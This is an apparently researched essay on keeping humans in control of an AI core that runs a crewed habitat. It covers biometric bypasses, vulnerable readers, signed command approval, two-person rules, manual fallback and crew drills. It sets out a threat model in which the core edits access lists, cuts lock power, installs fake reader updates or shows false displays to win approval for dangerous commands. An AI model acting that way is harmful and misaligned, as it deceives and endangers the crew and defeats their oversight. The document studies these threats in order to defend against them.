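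Biometric checks on phones have done badly in recent tests. Dan Borgogno and Javier Bernardo spent eight months testing eight banking and finance apps and five toolkits that developers use to add biometrics to Android apps. All 13 were vulnerable to at least one bypass, as Laskov (2026) reports in *Biometric authentication and how to bypass it*. Reality Defender, a company that sells deepfake detection, enrolled a synthetic face in Google's selfie-video sign-in, according to ID Tech Wire's *Reality Defender Enrolls Synthetic Face in Google Selfie Sign-In Test*. The company made only two attempts, too few to show how often enrolment accepts a fake.

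Oz Forensics reported that its software blocked every injected fake in a laboratory evaluation, including deepfake video and blended faces, without refusing any real users, according to Biometric Update's *BixeLab test shows Oz Forensics biometric IAD protects against deepfake fraud*. The figures come from the vendor, and the software may do worse against another laboratory's attacks.

Phones are hard to protect because the attacker usually owns the phone and can change its software. A control-room reader is easier to protect. Its camera can hold a secret key and digitally sign each image, so the computer can reject video from any other source. NIST recommends checking that the data comes from a known sensor. Signing works only if the AI controller can't obtain the camera's key or alter the computer that checks the signature.

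In the habitat, enrolment should also happen in person, with another crew member watching. Otherwise the core could enrol a synthetic face and never need to defeat the camera again.

### Stolen templates and insecure readers

In 2015 the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which keeps records on federal employees, disclosed that intruders had stolen the fingerprints of about 5.6 million people, up from its earlier estimate of 1.1 million. The fingerprints were part of a larger theft of background-investigation records covering 21.5 million people, according to OPM (2015). Dilanian (2015) reported in *OPM* that officials believed the theft was Chinese espionage.

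The agency said at the time that experts believed the potential to misuse the fingerprints was limited, but that this could change as technology developed. If it does, the victims can't replace their fingerprints the way a station can quickly replace a badge. Some methods store a transformed version of a template that the operator can cancel and replace, though NIST says that few such products are available.

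Storing each engineer's template on the engineer's own badge, and comparing it there or in the reader, limits the damage from a breach because an intruder can't steal 500 templates from one server. NIST prefers local comparison for much the same reason.

Biometric readers can be insecure. In June 2024 the security company Kaspersky (2024) announced that it had found 24 flaws in a biometric terminal made by ZKTeco. Attackers could have added people to the terminal's database, stolen biometric data and controlled the device remotely. The terminal is sold under several brand names, and Kaspersky says that its users include nuclear power plants, according to Biometric Update's *Kaspersky finds critical vulnerabilities in ZKTeco biometric access control terminal*. Accurate matching does not protect against flaws like these, because the terminal would correctly recognise an intruder who had been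 added to its database.

Two years later, CISA's *Anviz Multiple Products* (2026) warned of flaws that could let attackers take full control of devices from Anviz, whose products include fingerprint and face readers. The flaws affected every version of the software on two models. Customers in energy, defence and health care use the company's products. Anviz did not respond when CISA tried to coordinate a fix, but CISA knew of no attacks that had used the flaws.

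Neither case shows how common such flaws are. In a survey of security professionals by Mercury Security, 32% of respondents said that door controllers lack cybersecurity features, according to *More security professionals say access controllers lack cybersecurity features* (Jadhav, 2026). Mercury makes door controllers, and its survey measured opinions about missing features, not how many doors are insecure. But many of these devices now connect to cloud services and phones, so a flaw in one may be exposed to far more people than those at the door.

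### Who administers the gate

On 4 October 2021, a maintenance command accidentally disconnected Facebook's data centres from one another and from the internet. A checking tool should have blocked the command but had a bug. Facebook (2021) reports that the separate network engineers would normally have used to reach the equipment was also down. The company sent people to the data centres, where strict physical security delayed them further.

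Some employees also couldn't enter buildings and conference rooms because their digital badges had stopped working, according to a New York Times report carried by the NZ Herald. Security engineers told the newspaper that they couldn't get to server areas. Facebook's own account doesn't mention badges. Neither account indicates that biometrics were involved, but a fingerprint reader that depends on a central server would fail in the same way if its network went down.

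Facebook concluded that better daily security was worth a slower recovery from a rare failure. That is a reasonable choice for a social network, but it would be a poor one for a habitat whose crew might have five hours to reach a carbon dioxide remover.

Facebook's engineers were locked out by accident, and a faulty or hostile AI core could lock out a crew if it administered the doors. At an AI-run site, this risk matters more than any of the error rates. The core doesn't have to fool a fingerprint reader if it can change the list of authorized fingerprints. It could delete the crew from the list or add a contractor who has agreed to follow its instructions. If it installs the reader's software updates, it could install one that reports a match when nobody is there.

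The core could defeat a lock just by controlling its power. Some locks, such as magnetic ones, hold only while they have current, so the core could open them by cutting the power. Others need current to open, so the core could cut the power to keep everyone outside. A small change to the reader's matching threshold would be harder to notice. If the core made the threshold stricter, the reader would reject authorized people so often that somebody would eventually wedge the door open.

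The reader, its access list and its power supply therefore belong on the vital side, where CI Fortify already puts physical security systems. Changing the list should require a crew member to use a physical key, and the lock should have its own battery. The core may need data on who is in which compartment to plan ventilation, but a one-way link can supply it. Like any software account, the core should have only the rights its job requires.

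Even with all this in place, a fingerprint reader on the door to the habitat's air equipment would probably do more harm than good. All six people aboard are allowed in, and the core can't physically enter. With no strangers aboard, a false match is almost impossible, but a false non-match could keep a crew member away from the equipment in an emergency. A power station with hundreds of staff and regular contractors is different, because an AI might persuade or pay one of them to do something by hand. In the habitat, biometrics are more useful for approving commands.

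### Confirming that a person approved a command

When the core requests a reduction in oxygen, the gateway must verify that a crew member has agreed. An "approved" message is not enough, since software can send one. Even a button press on the panel is weak evidence if its signal passes through a computer that the core can alter.

In a stronger arrangement, each crew member carries a small device that holds a secret digital key. In the login version that NIST describes, the computer sends the device a random number, the person unlocks the key with a fingerprint or a PIN, and the device uses the key to sign the number. The computer then checks the signature with a matching public key. The number is new each time, so an attacker can't log in by replaying a recording of an earlier login.

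To adapt this for commands, the gateway would send the random number together with the exact command, such as "oxygen set point, 20.5%, six hours". The signature would then be valid only for that command, so if the core later changed 20.5 to 18, the signature would no longer match and the gateway would refuse the command. The device or panel must also show the crew member the text being signed, and must get that text from the gateway. Otherwise the core could display a harmless command while the crew member signed a dangerous one.

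Some schemes for approving the actions of AI agents already work this way, though they are mostly designed for shopping and office work. Under Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, a buyer who is present signs a record of the exact goods and price. If the buyer will be away, the agent acts under instructions the buyer signed earlier, such as a price limit. The equivalent in the habitat would be to approve either a single oxygen change or, for a week, any change that keeps oxygen between 20% and 22%. The weekly permission saves effort, but nobody checks the individual commands, so safety depends on the limits.

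Another approach is to send a request to the person's phone, as in CIBA, a standard from the OpenID Foundation. The software asks for permission, and the person accepts or refuses on this separate device. Both screens can show a short message so the person can check that the two refer to the same request.

NIST no longer accepts logins in which the user only compares two codes and taps "approve", because too many people tap without comparing. Attackers have exploited this through authentication fatigue attacks, sending repeated requests until the user accepts one to make them stop. NIST now requires the user to transfer a code between devices, for example by reading six digits on one screen and typing them on the other. The code works once and expires within ten minutes. NIST also recommends limiting how many requests the system can send.

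An AI controller could unintentionally cause the same fatigue by sending many sensible requests a day. Typing six random digits proves that someone is taking part, but not that they have read the command. The panel could instead require the crew member to type the new oxygen level. Someone who intended to approve 20.5% would then have to notice that the request was for 18%. The gateway could also cap the number of requests, so that the core would have to reserve them for important changes.

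### When the right person has the wrong information

A fingerprint reader can't detect whether a person understands the situation, has been deceived or is being threatened. Suppose the core reports a leak in compartment 3, lists the compartment as empty and requests approval to seal it. A crew member checks the core's display, believes it and approves. The reader has worked correctly and the signature is genuine, but the crew member may have approved sealing the compartment with someone asleep inside.

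One safeguard is to require two people, as the US military does for nuclear weapons. Under its two-person rule, nobody may be alone with a weapon, and each of the two must be able to recognise a wrong or unauthorised act by the other. In missile launch centres, the keys are too far apart for one officer to turn both. The second person is there to understand what the first is doing and object if it is wrong, not just to supply another fingerprint.

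How much this helps depends on where the two people get their information. Suppose that one crew member wrongly approves a dangerous request 5% of the time. If two people made such mistakes independently, both would approve only 0.25% of dangerous requests. But if half of the mistakes come from a false display that both people read, they approve together about

0.5 × 5% + (0.5 × 5%)² ≈ 2.6%

of the time. The second person has then cut the risk by only about half, for the same reason that a fourth computer adds little when all four share a power line.

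The second person should therefore confirm the facts another way. For compartment 3, that could mean calling everyone by voice, looking through the window in the door, and reading the compartment's own pressure gauge. One person who does this may be better protection than two who look at the same screen. At a power station, the operator could phone a colleague at the equipment, using a number the operator already has rather than one the AI supplies. A voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking, which may be why NIST doesn't allow voice recognition. The two should therefore also agree on questions that only the colleague could answer.

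Two-person approval also makes coercion harder, because someone has to threaten both people, who should preferably be in different places. Some access systems let users under threat present a particular finger that opens the door as usual but also raises a silent alarm. This could work against a human intruder, but it would achieve little against a core that received the alarm and controlled something the crew needed.

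The drawback of requiring two people is that a second person may not be available. With six people aboard, some will be asleep and one may be ill or on the wrong side of a sealed door. The crew could require two people for anything that gives the core more power, such as reconnecting it, raising its limits or reprogramming the backup controller, and let any one person take power away from it. Disconnecting the core by mistake might lose a day's planning, whereas reconnecting it by mistake could kill everyone. For the same reason, the switch that disconnects the core probably shouldn't have a fingerprint reader.

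### Emergency exits and urgent repairs

Building codes generally require doors on escape routes to open from the inside without a key, a code or any special knowledge. A biometric reader may control who comes in, but people must be able to leave by pushing a bar or turning a handle. The bar or handle should work the latch mechanically, because if it only sends a request to a computer, whoever controls the computer can keep the door locked.

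A magnetic lock that releases when the power fails lets people out, but it also lets anyone in. A latch that stays locked from the outside but always opens by hand from the inside avoids this problem, and is usually the better choice for a room with vital controls.

The habitat's pressure doors are an exception, because a door that always opened could let the air out. The pressure switch in the motor circuit and the hand crank must determine whether the door is safe to open. A fingerprint is irrelevant to that, so the circuit shouldn't include a fingerprint check.

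In an emergency, getting in quickly can matter as much as getting out. Biometric readers are also most likely to refuse the right people then, because those people may be wearing gloves or masks, or have burnt or bleeding hands. Darkness alone can cause a rejection. Howard, Plesh and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Presentation Attack Detection in Remote Identity Validation Scenarios*, photographed 634 volunteers with three models of smartphone and ran the pictures through nine commercial systems for detecting fake faces. All the pictures showed real people, so every rejection was an error.

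In office lighting, seven of the nine systems wrongly rejected fewer than 3% of people on every phone. At 20 lux or less, about as dim as emergency lighting, only one did. One system rejected almost nobody in office light but 66% of people in the dark on its worst phone. Howard and colleagues estimated that a typical system's error rate would rise from 1.4% to 5.4%. The vendors had set up their systems to reject about 1% of people, so an advertised error rate may be a poor guide to how a system performs in a control room after the lights have failed.

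A biometric reader with its own lamp would probably do better than a phone, and an operator can test this by switching off the lights and asking staff to come in wearing their emergency equipment. The room still needs a way in that works without the reader. A mechanical key in a sealed box near the door would do, provided staff can watch the box. Anyone can break the seal in a few seconds, and the others will see that it is broken.

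## Whether people can run the system after the AI is disconnected

Disconnecting the core removes one danger for the crew, but something else must then take over life support in time because, unlike most factories, life support has no safe "off" state. In October 1976 the Soviet spacecraft Soyuz 23 landed in a freezing lake. The cosmonauts had switched off systems to save power, and the ventilation had to stay closed to keep water out. Rescuers found them alive but incapacitated by carbon dioxide, according to NASA's *Carbon Dioxide (CO2)*.

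### How long the air lasts

If carbon dioxide removal stops, each person adds the gas at a rate ṅ, in moles a day, to their share V of the air. The ideal gas law gives the time until its pressure has risen by Δp:

t = VΔp / (ṅRT)

where R is the gas constant and T is the absolute temperature. NASA puts the output of an astronaut who exercises daily at 1.04 kg a day, or about 23.6 moles. Suppose the gas starts at NASA's limit of 3 mmHg (0.4 kilopascals) and the crew can accept a rise of 1.7 kilopascals. They would end up at about 2% carbon dioxide, slightly above the peak of 14.9 mmHg that the Apollo 13 crew lived through in 1970. At 22°C, a base with 25 cubic metres of air per person would have

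(25 × 1,700) / (23.6 × 8.314 × 295) ≈ 0.73 days,

or about 18 hours. The six-person habitat has only 15 cubic metres per person, so its crew would have about ten and a half hours. If all six were shut in one compartment, they would have about two.

The earlier times ran until the gas reached 4%. These are shorter because people making repairs need to be fit to work. Astronauts have reported headaches from about 2.8 mmHg, and fatigue and nausea above 4.5. The habitat would pass 4.5 mmHg little more than an hour after removal stopped. Several recent studies found no loss of mental performance at the levels usual in spacecraft and submarines, but these studies are weak evidence about a crew near the end of their ten hours.

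Hard physical work shortens the time. By NASA's figures, a person exercising at 75% of their maximum capacity gives off about seven times as much carbon dioxide as during ordinary activity. One crew member working that hard on a repair would roughly double the whole crew's carbon dioxide output.

The crew also have to notice the failure, find the cause and agree on a response within the same ten hours. In 2007 the space station's crew took more than two days to restart the Russian computers, even with expert help from the ground.

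### Faults that leave no time for a person

A leak is much faster. By rough calculation, a round hole one centimetre across would cut the habitat's pressure by 30% in about half an hour, and a two-centimetre hole would do so in less than ten minutes. Someone awake and nearby might close the right door in time, but someone asleep in the leaking compartment probably would not.

*Spacecraft Dormancy Autonomy Analysis for a Crewed Martian Mission* (Badger, Higbee and colleagues, 2018) uses the term *time to criticality* for the time between the first sign of a problem and serious harm to operations if no person responds. Its estimates for existing systems, mostly on the International Space Station, vary enormously.

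| Function | Time to criticality |
|---|---|
| Distributing power | Milliseconds |
| Controlling the spacecraft's orientation | Seconds to minutes |
| Managing cabin pressure | Minutes to hours |
| Conditioning the air | Minutes (too much oxygen) to months |
| Generating power | Hours to days |

No person can respond in milliseconds, so protection against short circuits has to be automatic. On a public grid, for example, relays have to cut off a short circuit within a fraction of a second. A person is a realistic fallback for carbon dioxide removal, however, so an operator has to decide on the fallback for each function separately.

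### NASA's rules for taking over

In NASA-STD-8719.29, its standard for human rating (certifying that a spacecraft is safe enough to carry people), NASA (2023) defines manual control as the crew's ability to "bypass automation in order to exert direct control" over a system. Choosing among flight-path options offered by the automatic guidance does not count. By the same reasoning, a panel that lets the habitat's crew choose only among the core's suggested oxygen settings would not give them manual control.

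A person can control a system manually without operating every part. NASA gives the example of a rocket engine, where a crew member probably couldn't operate each fuel valve individually but could use a throttle to move them all together. In the habitat, a single switch could make a remover's own controller run its fans, heaters and valves in the right order. The crew would also need instruments that show whether the remover was working.

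*Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (Bayt, 2024), NASA document HEOMD-003, sets out similar rules for missions beyond low Earth orbit. The table applies some of the shared requirements to the habitat.

| Requirement | What it would mean in the habitat |
|---|---|
| Withstand at least one failure without a catastrophe, not counting emergency equipment | A second carbon dioxide remover counts, but breathing masks do not |
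| Withstand at least one mistaken action by an operator, even after another failure | Pressing one wrong switch must not stop the only working remover |
| Keep vital functions running without Earth | The backup cannot depend on instructions sent by radio |
| Let the crew override high-level automation, if the handover itself won't cause a catastrophe | The crew can disconnect the core, and the backup is ready when they do |

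The condition in the last row is sensible, since nobody should switch to manual control when it can't work, but it could also reward bad design. If only the core can run a habitat, its builder could argue that any handover would be catastrophic and leave out the switch. Both documents partly address this problem by requiring some way to limit the harm from dangerous software behaviour, because it is very difficult to prove that complex software will never behave dangerously. A better solution is to design the habitat so that the handover is safe at any time.

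The backup will have enough power only if limits are placed on the AI core's battery use before anyone disconnects the core. Suppose the vital equipment draws 2 kilowatts and the crew need 12 hours to get the solar panels charging again after a failure. The backup then needs 24 kilowatt-hours in reserve. If the core has run the battery down to 5 kilowatt-hours, the backup will start but stop two and a half hours later. A separate controller should therefore prevent the core from using the reserve.

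HEOMD-003 also covers a software error that stops every copy of a program at once. Bayt prefers that other equipment be able to do the whole job. Repairing or restarting the software is acceptable if it can be done before a catastrophe. Otherwise, the programme has to justify accepting the risk. In the habitat, restarting a controller might be a reasonable backup for carbon dioxide removal, but not for a leak.

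These are requirements for automation in general, not results from tests of AI controllers. Designers can use them as a good list of what to provide, but a crew with all the listed switches could still be too slow or confused to use them.

### Fallback modes in medical devices

Hospitals face a similar problem on a smaller scale. Some ventilators automatically adjust a patient's oxygen based on a sensor reading, and some pumps adjust insulin based on blood sugar. The US Food and Drug Administration's non-binding guidance on such devices, *Technical Considerations for Medical Devices with Physiologic Closed-Loop Control Technology* (2023), defines a fallback mode as the state a device enters when it stops operating because it has detected a fault, according to RegDesk, a regulatory consultancy.

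The right fallback depends on the treatment. An insulin pump that loses its sensor can often return to a preset rate, which is safer than stopping or continuing to act on a bad reading. A ventilator can't safely stop, because the patient depends on it to breathe. If it does stop, a nurse can keep the patient breathing by squeezing a bag by hand, but this takes one person per patient. If a faulty update stopped twenty ventilators on a ward with five nurses, the nurses could keep only five of the twenty patients breathing at a time.

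The definition also shows why fallback modes are less reliable protection against an AI's mistakes, since the device has to detect a fault first. A broken sensor is fairly easy to detect, but an AI that confidently chooses the wrong dose may show no sign of a fault. In that case, a separate monitor or a person has to start the fallback. The FDA lists automation bias, the tendency to believe automated information without checking it, among the hazards of these devices, so the person may not act. The FDA's guidance has no specific recommendations on machine learning, and the agency asks manufacturers to discuss such designs with it.

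### Manual operation in Ukraine and Norway

On 23 December 2015, attackers disconnected 30 substations belonging to Kyivoblenergo, a Ukrainian electricity distributor, for three hours. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) records that the attack also affected other parts of the distribution grid and forced operators to switch to manual mode. Crews travelled to substations and closed the breakers by hand. Even after power was restored, the companies were still running "under constrained operations", according to a later US government report quoted by Power Magazine.

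This is good evidence that people can restart a grid without its usual computers. They could do it because the breakers still worked by hand and the crews knew how to operate them. Three hours would also fit within the habitat's ten and a half hours, but not within the two hours available in a sealed compartment. The customers had no power until the crews arrived, and a habitat's crew might not survive a similar wait if the fault was a leak.

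A ransomware attack in March 2019 forced Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, to work without many of its computers for weeks. Its smelters have no safe "off" state, because the molten metal solidifies if the power is off for too long, but they kept running with more manual work. The division that shapes aluminium into products fell to about half its normal output in the first days. Staff worked from printed orders, and some retired employees who knew the old methods came back to help. The company estimated the cost in the first half of the year at 550 to 650 million kroner.

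Running at half the normal output is expensive for a metal company, but restoring even half of the carbon dioxide removal the crew needed would be quite useful in the habitat. The gas would build up half as fast, so they would have about 21 hours instead of ten and a half.

Both cases involved human attackers and ordinary automation, and the people who took over had done the work by hand or knew someone who had. A plant that has relied on an AI controller for ten years may have no such staff left.

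### Skills that fade

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the tasks it can't handle, while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. The person who has to take over therefore faces the hardest situations with little recent experience.

People who rely on automation keep some manual skills better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots were rusty but could mostly still scan the instruments and handle the controls. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. The habitat's crew may likewise remember how to start a remover but not realise that they need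 to.

Evidence on how AI affects people's skills is recent and comes from other kinds of work. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres who had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients in the three months before it was introduced and 22.4% in the three months after. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the fall, but such a rapid change suggests that skills could decline quickly.

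People may also never acquire the skill. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 mostly junior programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. Those with the assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterwards, and the others averaged 67%. A habitat crew that trained only with the core switched on might do well in every exercise but learn little about running the habitat without it.

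None of these studies measured people taking over a physical plant from an AI, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Regular practice is still a worthwhile precaution, because running the habitat without the core one day in thirty would lose the crew only about 3% of whatever the core saves.

### Empty habitats and distant crews

Sometimes nobody is present to take over. Badger and colleagues considered a spacecraft that would orbit Mars empty while its crew worked on the surface, during a stay of about 500 days. For two to three weeks of that time, the Sun would block nearly all communication with Earth. The crew could reach the spacecraft only when its orbit allowed.

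An empty spacecraft doesn't need breathable air, which is the most urgent thing to maintain when a crew is aboard, but it must still be usable when the crew return. If its temperature control fails, water can freeze in the pipes or condense on the electronics, and too much pressure can damage the structure. Badger and colleagues therefore wanted every system to be able to go several hours or more without a human response. This is difficult for power distribution, where current systems may need a response within milliseconds. The power system could meet the target by automatically switching off less important loads and connecting another source.

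Simpler connections between systems would also help, because a fault in one computer could otherwise trigger an emergency response in healthy equipment. Much of this depends on the design of the spacecraft rather than the sophistication of its software. To be able to switch off the AI in an empty habitat, an operator needs fixed controllers that can hold temperature and pressure until somebody arrives.

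A crew on the way to Mars would be present but short of expertise. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, counts about 70 flight controllers supporting the space station over three daily shifts, with about 660 years of combined console experience. They watch the data, guide the crew through procedures and catch mistakes as they happen. The station has averaged 1.7 vehicle incidents a year that needed urgent diagnosis. At that rate, the crew on a three-year Mars mission would face about five.

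A message to Mars and its reply can take up to 40 minutes in total, according to *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions* (Anderson, 2026). In ten and a half hours, a crew could exchange about 15 messages with experts on Earth, which might be enough to solve a problem with a carbon dioxide remover. During a leak, the crew would have to act without help from Earth. The habitat on the Moon can get a reply within a few seconds if the radio link works.

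NASA researchers expect AI to fill part of this gap, so a Mars crew who disconnect it could lose their best source of advice. Separating advice from control can avoid some of that loss. A diagnostic program that receives readings over a one-way link can keep running after the crew cut the core's path to the equipment. If the crew no longer trust the core's judgement, they need a different program or written procedures. Vera notes that current response procedures are only "one failure deep", so a crew facing two failures at once may have no written procedure to follow.

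The people who would have to run the system without the AI seem to want the option. Anderson surveyed a specialised group of 123 people, and 25 replied, most of whom had experience as astronauts or in simulated missions. None favoured letting AI make decisions fully autonomously, and the respondents considered an always-available override essential. With so few replies, the survey is only a rough guide to opinion, and it doesn't show whether people could use an override well.

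### A simple controller instead of a person

Some machines cannot be controlled manually, however skilled the operator. Certain fighter aircraft are unstable by design, and a computer has to adjust their control surfaces many times a second, which no pilot could do by hand. NASA makes an exception to manual steering for the part of a launch when the limits on a rocket's path are so tight that a pilot could only follow the automatic guidance.

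Engineers who favour automatic backups reply that people are the wrong fallback, because they react more slowly than a conventional controller, get tired and can forget how to run a remover. The space station already relies on many simple automatic responses to urgent faults, and runtime assurance applies the same idea to an AI.

This reply is convincing for the first minutes or hours. If the habitat's backup starts its remover automatically, nobody has to remember a procedure, and if the backup fails too, people can use the ten and a half hours for repairs.

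The argument is weaker when the disconnection lasts days or weeks. A simple controller can run a fan but can't replace its bearing, and it can respond only to conditions its designers foresaw. Somebody also has to decide when to disconnect the core, which means recognising that something is wrong while the core's display looks normal. The airline pilots had trouble with this kind of skill. A good backup controller therefore changes what people have to do, but they still have to practise it.

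A plant that adopted AI because conventional controls could not handle the process has no simple controller to fall back on. At the chemical plant in Yokogawa's trial, the operators who used to set the valves by hand could probably do so again while they still have the skill. Once they have retired, the plant would have to shut down if it lost the AI. That may be acceptable for a distillation column, but a designer should not create the same dependence in a system that keeps people alive.

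### Drills with the AI switched off

Timed drills would show whether people can take over. In the habitat, someone would switch off the core without warning, along with its displays, stored documents and other services, and record how long the crew took to notice, act correctly and stabilise the air. Some drills should take place at night, with one person playing a casualty and no help from the ground. An observer with spare absorbers ready could stop the drill long before the air became harmful.

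The ten and a half hours should be compared with the crew's slowest realistic time, not their average. A crew who usually need 40 minutes but once took nine hours have very little margin. The backup controller should be on in some drills and off in others, because a crew who only practise with a working backup will not find out whether they can manage without one.

Passing a few drills is weak evidence that a crew can reliably run the system without the AI. A crew that passes 20 out of 20 drills could still have a true failure rate as high as about 14%, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 5% would take 59 consecutive passes, or almost five years of monthly drills. Operators of similar sites should therefore pool their results, and use simulators for emergencies that are too dangerous to stage.

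Drills could also measure skill loss. An operator could have half the crews practise manual control every month and the other half work only with the AI, then test both groups in a simulator after six months and again after a year. If the second group became much slower, the operator would know how often people need to practise. For an empty habitat, the equivalent test is to switch off the AI and leave everything alone for three weeks, the longest the Sun would block contact with a spacecraft at Mars.

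No operator of an AI-run plant seems to have published results like these. The tests need little new technology, but they require an operator to give up the AI's benefits for a while and risk an embarrassing result. If people are too slow, the operator can add absorbers or stored power to give them more time, or make the backup automatic.
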